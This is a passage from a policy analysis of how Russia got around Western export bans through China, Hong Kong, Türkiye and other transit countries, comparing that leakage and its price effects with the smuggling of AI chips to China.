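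The ranking changes if goods from the rest of the world are included. Re:Russia (2024) found that 38% of Russia's military imports in the first ten months of 2023 came through mainland China and 30.9% through Hong Kong, compared with 6.9% through Türkiye and 3.3% through the UAE. Companies from the sanctioning countries had produced 48.5% of the goods.

Central Asia seems to matter less than its reputation suggests. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a later edition of the Kyiv series, found little evidence that exporters had redirected priority goods on a large scale through Kazakhstan and Russia's other customs union partners. The main exception was network equipment, whose exporters included Sweden, the United States and Latvia. But the figures are incomplete for places smugglers might use. Kazakhstan's reports stop in February 2024, and the UAE publishes no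 detailed trade statistics.

### How much of the trade the bans stopped

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It combines Russian customs records up to December 2023 with a database of the bans that 35 countries imposed. Its difference-in-differences method compares the change in sanctioned imports after the invasion with the change in other imports. This method assumes that the two would have moved together without sanctions, which is reasonable because they did so before the war.

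Russia's imports of a product from countries that had banned its sale fell by an average of 55% relative to other imports, and by 72% at the end of 2023. Over the whole period, its imports of sanctioned products from friendlier places, such as China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the UAE, rose by 138%, but from a smaller base. Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so the new routes replaced about half of what the bans had stopped.

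Russian customs records list both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them, so Egorov and colleagues could also check whether production had moved. They found that it had mostly stayed in place, with new dealers handling the output. Almost all of the increase from friendly countries consisted of goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds of it came from factories in countries that had banned the sale. This is the best statistical evidence from any of the older controls that dispersed distribution causes more leakage than dispersed manufacturing.

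Some of the remaining third could involve Western companies' foreign plants. If an American company packages a chip in a country without sanctions, for example, customs may record that country as the place of origin. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, reports that several Western companies with factories or subsidiaries in Asia export goods to Russia through China or Hong Kong.

Estimates for the 50 priority goods differ more. The KSE Institute (2024), the research group behind the Kyiv tracker, put imports of these goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) also found that imports of battlefield goods had returned almost to pre-invasion levels. But the 2026 tracker reports that the value of priority imports fell by more than half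 for an extended period.

Tougher enforcement in 2024 may explain part of the difference, but the estimates also use different data. The older ones used records of individual shipments into Russia, which became much less complete after 2023. The tracker adds up what other countries report selling to Russia, and Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that this misses a meaningful amount of trade. The true fall was therefore probably less than half.

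The tracker's findings on processors are the most relevant to AI chips, since the same customs code covers GPUs. Mainland China replaced the sanctioning countries as the supplier of many other goods, such as power converters, but Hong Kong replaced them for processors and other integrated circuits. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of those chips still come from companies based in the sanctioning countries. Buyers depend more on dealers to reach manufacturers when fewer factories can make a product.

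### What Russia pays

If the bans made trade harder, prices should have risen. Most studies find that they did, but by very different amounts.

*The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (Lefebvre, 2026) compares what each country charged Russia for a product with what it charged other customers. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) uses other countries' export records to compare the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* gives Korhonen and Simola's average across 14 exporting countries, and Charter 97's *FT* (2025) gives their figure for China.

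| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | Price per kilogram of sanctioned and other products, whatever their source, to the end of 2023 | No extra increase for sanctioned products |
| Lefebvre | The same product from the same country, sold to Russia and to others | Up more than 20% on average in 2023, and 40% for the 50 priority goods |
| Korhonen and Simola | Controlled and other goods, 2021 to 2024 | Controlled goods up 75% across 14 countries, and 87% from China |
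| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia and China's other customers pay for Chinese priority goods | Russia paid about 300% more in 2025 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers and the world price | Under 50% more for most of the war |

These results can be true at the same time. Suppose Russia used to buy a German bearing for $10, when a similar Chinese one cost $6. Russia switches to the Chinese bearing, and its maker raises the price for Russian customers to $10. A study of the Chinese price would find a 67% increase, while a study of the average price Russia pays for bearings would find none. Russia is still worse off if the Chinese bearing wears out sooner. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that Russia's new suppliers were cheaper.

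The dollar value of trade can rise even when supply falls. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the average price roughly doubled.

Lefebvre attributes most of the price increase to market power, because the remaining sellers know that Russia has few alternatives. Transport and insurance added only about 3%. Most estimates for Russia are in the same range as the 50% to 100% markup on smuggled AI chips in China, although black market prices and customs values are measured differently.

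### Pressure on transit countries and their banks

In December 2023, the United States authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. This threat affected traders who had never dealt with an American company, because their banks needed access to dollars.

India is the sharpest example. Its monthly exports to Russia of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods were around $1 million to $10 million in 2023, but reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, according to Risinger and colleagues. In July, a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to India's banking association with a barely disguised threat. Exports fell to $7 million in September, 95% less than in August. They had peaked after the letter, perhaps because banks took some weeks to react or traders rushed out their last orders. India and Russia were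 also trying to balance their trade, which may have contributed.

Pressure on Türkiye worked less well at first. Transit of European goods stopped after the American secretary of state visited in early 2023, but it resumed in April, according to JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve*. The threat to banks had a longer-lasting effect. Türkiye's exports of priority goods to Russia in the three months to August 2024 were down 78.1% from a year earlier, to $13.5 million (S&P Global, 2024). Trade in ordinary goods fell too. An analysis by the Russian news outlet The Bell, cited in Koning (2024), found that all Russian imports from Türkiye were down 33.8% from 2023, and those from Kazakhstan 24.5%.

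Türkiye supplied too few priority goods for this to change the total much. Its quarterly exports had fallen by about $48 million, while Russia was still importing $1.44 billion of priority goods a quarter from all sources, 21.7% less than a year before.

The effect was larger for European components. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the EU's bans raised the cost of trading with Russia by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would. After enforcement tightened and transit countries came under political pressure in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level. De La Feld reports a similar drop in indirect exports alone, from between 13% and 24% of the pre-war average to 6%. The EU also extended its bans to every relevant category of military goods, so the pressure can't explain the whole drop.

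As officials closed the route through Belarus and looked harder at Türkiye, the UAE and the former Soviet states, traders responded partly by shifting business toward China, according to B4Ukraine. China's trade is so large that extra orders attract less attention there than in Georgia or Kazakhstan. China is also harder to threaten, because sanctions on a major Chinese bank could leave American companies unable to pay their suppliers. Edward Fishman, a former US Treasury official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia*, asked, "do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?"

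*To Comply or Not to Comply* finds that, in neutral countries, multinationals with headquarters in sanctioning countries reduced their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia, while local companies increased theirs. Companies that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more. This fits the earlier argument that the United States has more influence over a large contract manufacturer than over a small reseller. But the study also finds that the multinationals sold more to countries friendly with Russia, so some of them may have obeyed the ban themselves while supplying somebody who didn't.

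In February 2026, the European Commission proposed using a stronger measure, a ban on exporting particular goods to countries suspected of passing them on to Russia. The American license requirement for AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries is a milder version of the same idea.

### How AI chips differ

| | Centrifuge parts for Libya | Electronics for Russia | AI chips for China |
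|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one item | Probably tens of dollars for the Malaysian parts | Often a few dollars for a chip, far more for a machine tool | About $31,000 |
| Size | Small metal parts, shipped by the container | Thousands of small chips can fit in a suitcase | One person can carry a GPU, but a server with eight weighs over 100 kg |
| Makers | Many workshops for simple parts, few for rotors | Many for most goods | TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips |
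| Substitutes | Other workshops | Chinese versions of many goods | Weaker Chinese chips, or renting chips abroad |
| Servicing | Specialists to assemble and run the machines | None for a chip in a missile, regular service for a machine tool | Replacements for failed chips and software updates |
| Quantity needed | About 1 million parts, in complete sets | A steady supply while the war lasts | Thousands for a large training run, but smaller numbers are useful |

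If SCOPE's three earlier shipments were each as large as the one officials seized, the company made about 100,000 centrifuge parts for $3.4 million, a price of roughly $34 each.

The Malaysian factory is the strongest precedent for worrying about dispersed assembly, but its products were easy to make. A company with 30 employees could produce them from ordinary aluminum, on machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan. AI chips are too hard for such a workshop to make, so a server plant in a country with weak laws still has to get its GPUs from TSMC's customers, who can stop deliveries if the GPUs go missing. The precedent would become more relevant if many foundries could make leading AI chips.

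High prices make AI chips easier to track. GPU smuggling and the trade in priority goods for Russia are similar in dollar value, although Risinger and colleagues contrast the "spy-like" smuggling of GPUs with Russia's need for ordinary trade on a large scale. Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in two years is worth around $1.8 billion a quarter at $31,000 each, against $1.44 billion of priority goods for Russia. Those GPUs would fill only about 7,300 servers a quarter. It is practical to record each $300,000 server and check the location of its chips, but impossible to register every $3 chip that might end up in a drone. High prices also give smugglers the money for better deception, including warehouses full of replica servers.

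US pressure on the places that AI chip smugglers use also has a better chance of working than pressure on Russia's suppliers. Russia's most important helper is China, which the United States finds very hard to threaten. For AI chips, China is the destination, and the smugglers in the known cases needed buyers or transit points in places such as Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, which all trade heavily with the United States. Hong Kong is an exception in both cases.

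Banks could be as useful for AI chips as they were in India. Hilgenstock and colleagues argue for using the financial system to enforce the controls on Russia. A bank can see payments that a chip seller can't. EarthMade's bank, for example, could have questioned the payments from Malaysian shipping companies.

Remote access to chips has no equivalent in the older cases. A missile has to carry its chips, and Libya needed centrifuges on its own soil, but a Chinese company can train a model on GPUs that stay in Indonesia.

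Manufacturers have less power than one might expect to make smuggled equipment useless by refusing to support it. Computer-controlled machine tools need spare parts and skilled maintenance, but they and their components are the only tier of the priority list in which Russia's imports have grown since 2022. Most now come from China, and Russia pays about 300% more for them than China's other customers do. Some still come from Europe, and OCCRP's *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms* found Italian-made lathes among the goods reaching Russia through Türkiye. Chinese buyers pay extra for smuggled GPUs, so they evidently also expect to manage without Nvidia's support.

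### Whether leaky controls are worth having

One reading of the record on Russia is that controls leak wherever traders can find another route. According to Lefebvre, Russia fully replaced nearly two-thirds of the 50 priority goods with imports from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Ukrainian officials regularly find Western components in Russian weapons, and Russia reportedly launched more than 4,600 Geran-2 drones, which use such parts, in the first seven weeks of 2026. An army can also take its share of imports first and leave the shortages to civilian factories.

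The other reading is that controls still impose costs when buyers get around them. Lefebvre argues that sanctions create economic pressure through circumvention itself, because each detour costs the buyer money. The best support for this view comes from Egorov and colleagues, who found that Russian companies that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned lost 14% of their revenue compared with similar companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Companies with military contracts lost revenue too, so the state didn't manage to shield all of its suppliers. However, the study measured sales, and a company can lose revenue without making fewer missiles.

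Lefebvre's argument needs a limit, or every smuggled shipment would count as a success for the controls. One way to set it is to ask how much the higher price adds to the total cost of what the buyer is building. If chips make up 1% of a missile's cost and their price rises by 40%, the missile costs 0.4% more, which would matter little to an army at war. If AI chips make up half the cost of a data center and smuggling adds 50% to 100% to their price, the data center costs 25% to 50% more. Leaky controls are therefore easier to justify for AI chips than for the electronics that go into weapons.

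Quantity also matters more for AI chips than for chips used in missiles. A missile maker needs a few chips per missile and gains little from having ten times as many, whereas an AI developer can use nearly every GPU it can get. A control that stops half the supply leaves the developer with roughly half the computing power, even if smuggling continues.

Delay is the weaker part of the argument. In the data from Egorov and colleagues, extra shipments from friendly countries began one to two months after the first ban on a product. If GPU smugglers adapt as quickly to the license requirement of November 19, 2026, chips that would have gone through the five listed countries should start going through others between mid-December and mid-January. BIS would already need to be watching exports to the five countries' neighbors.
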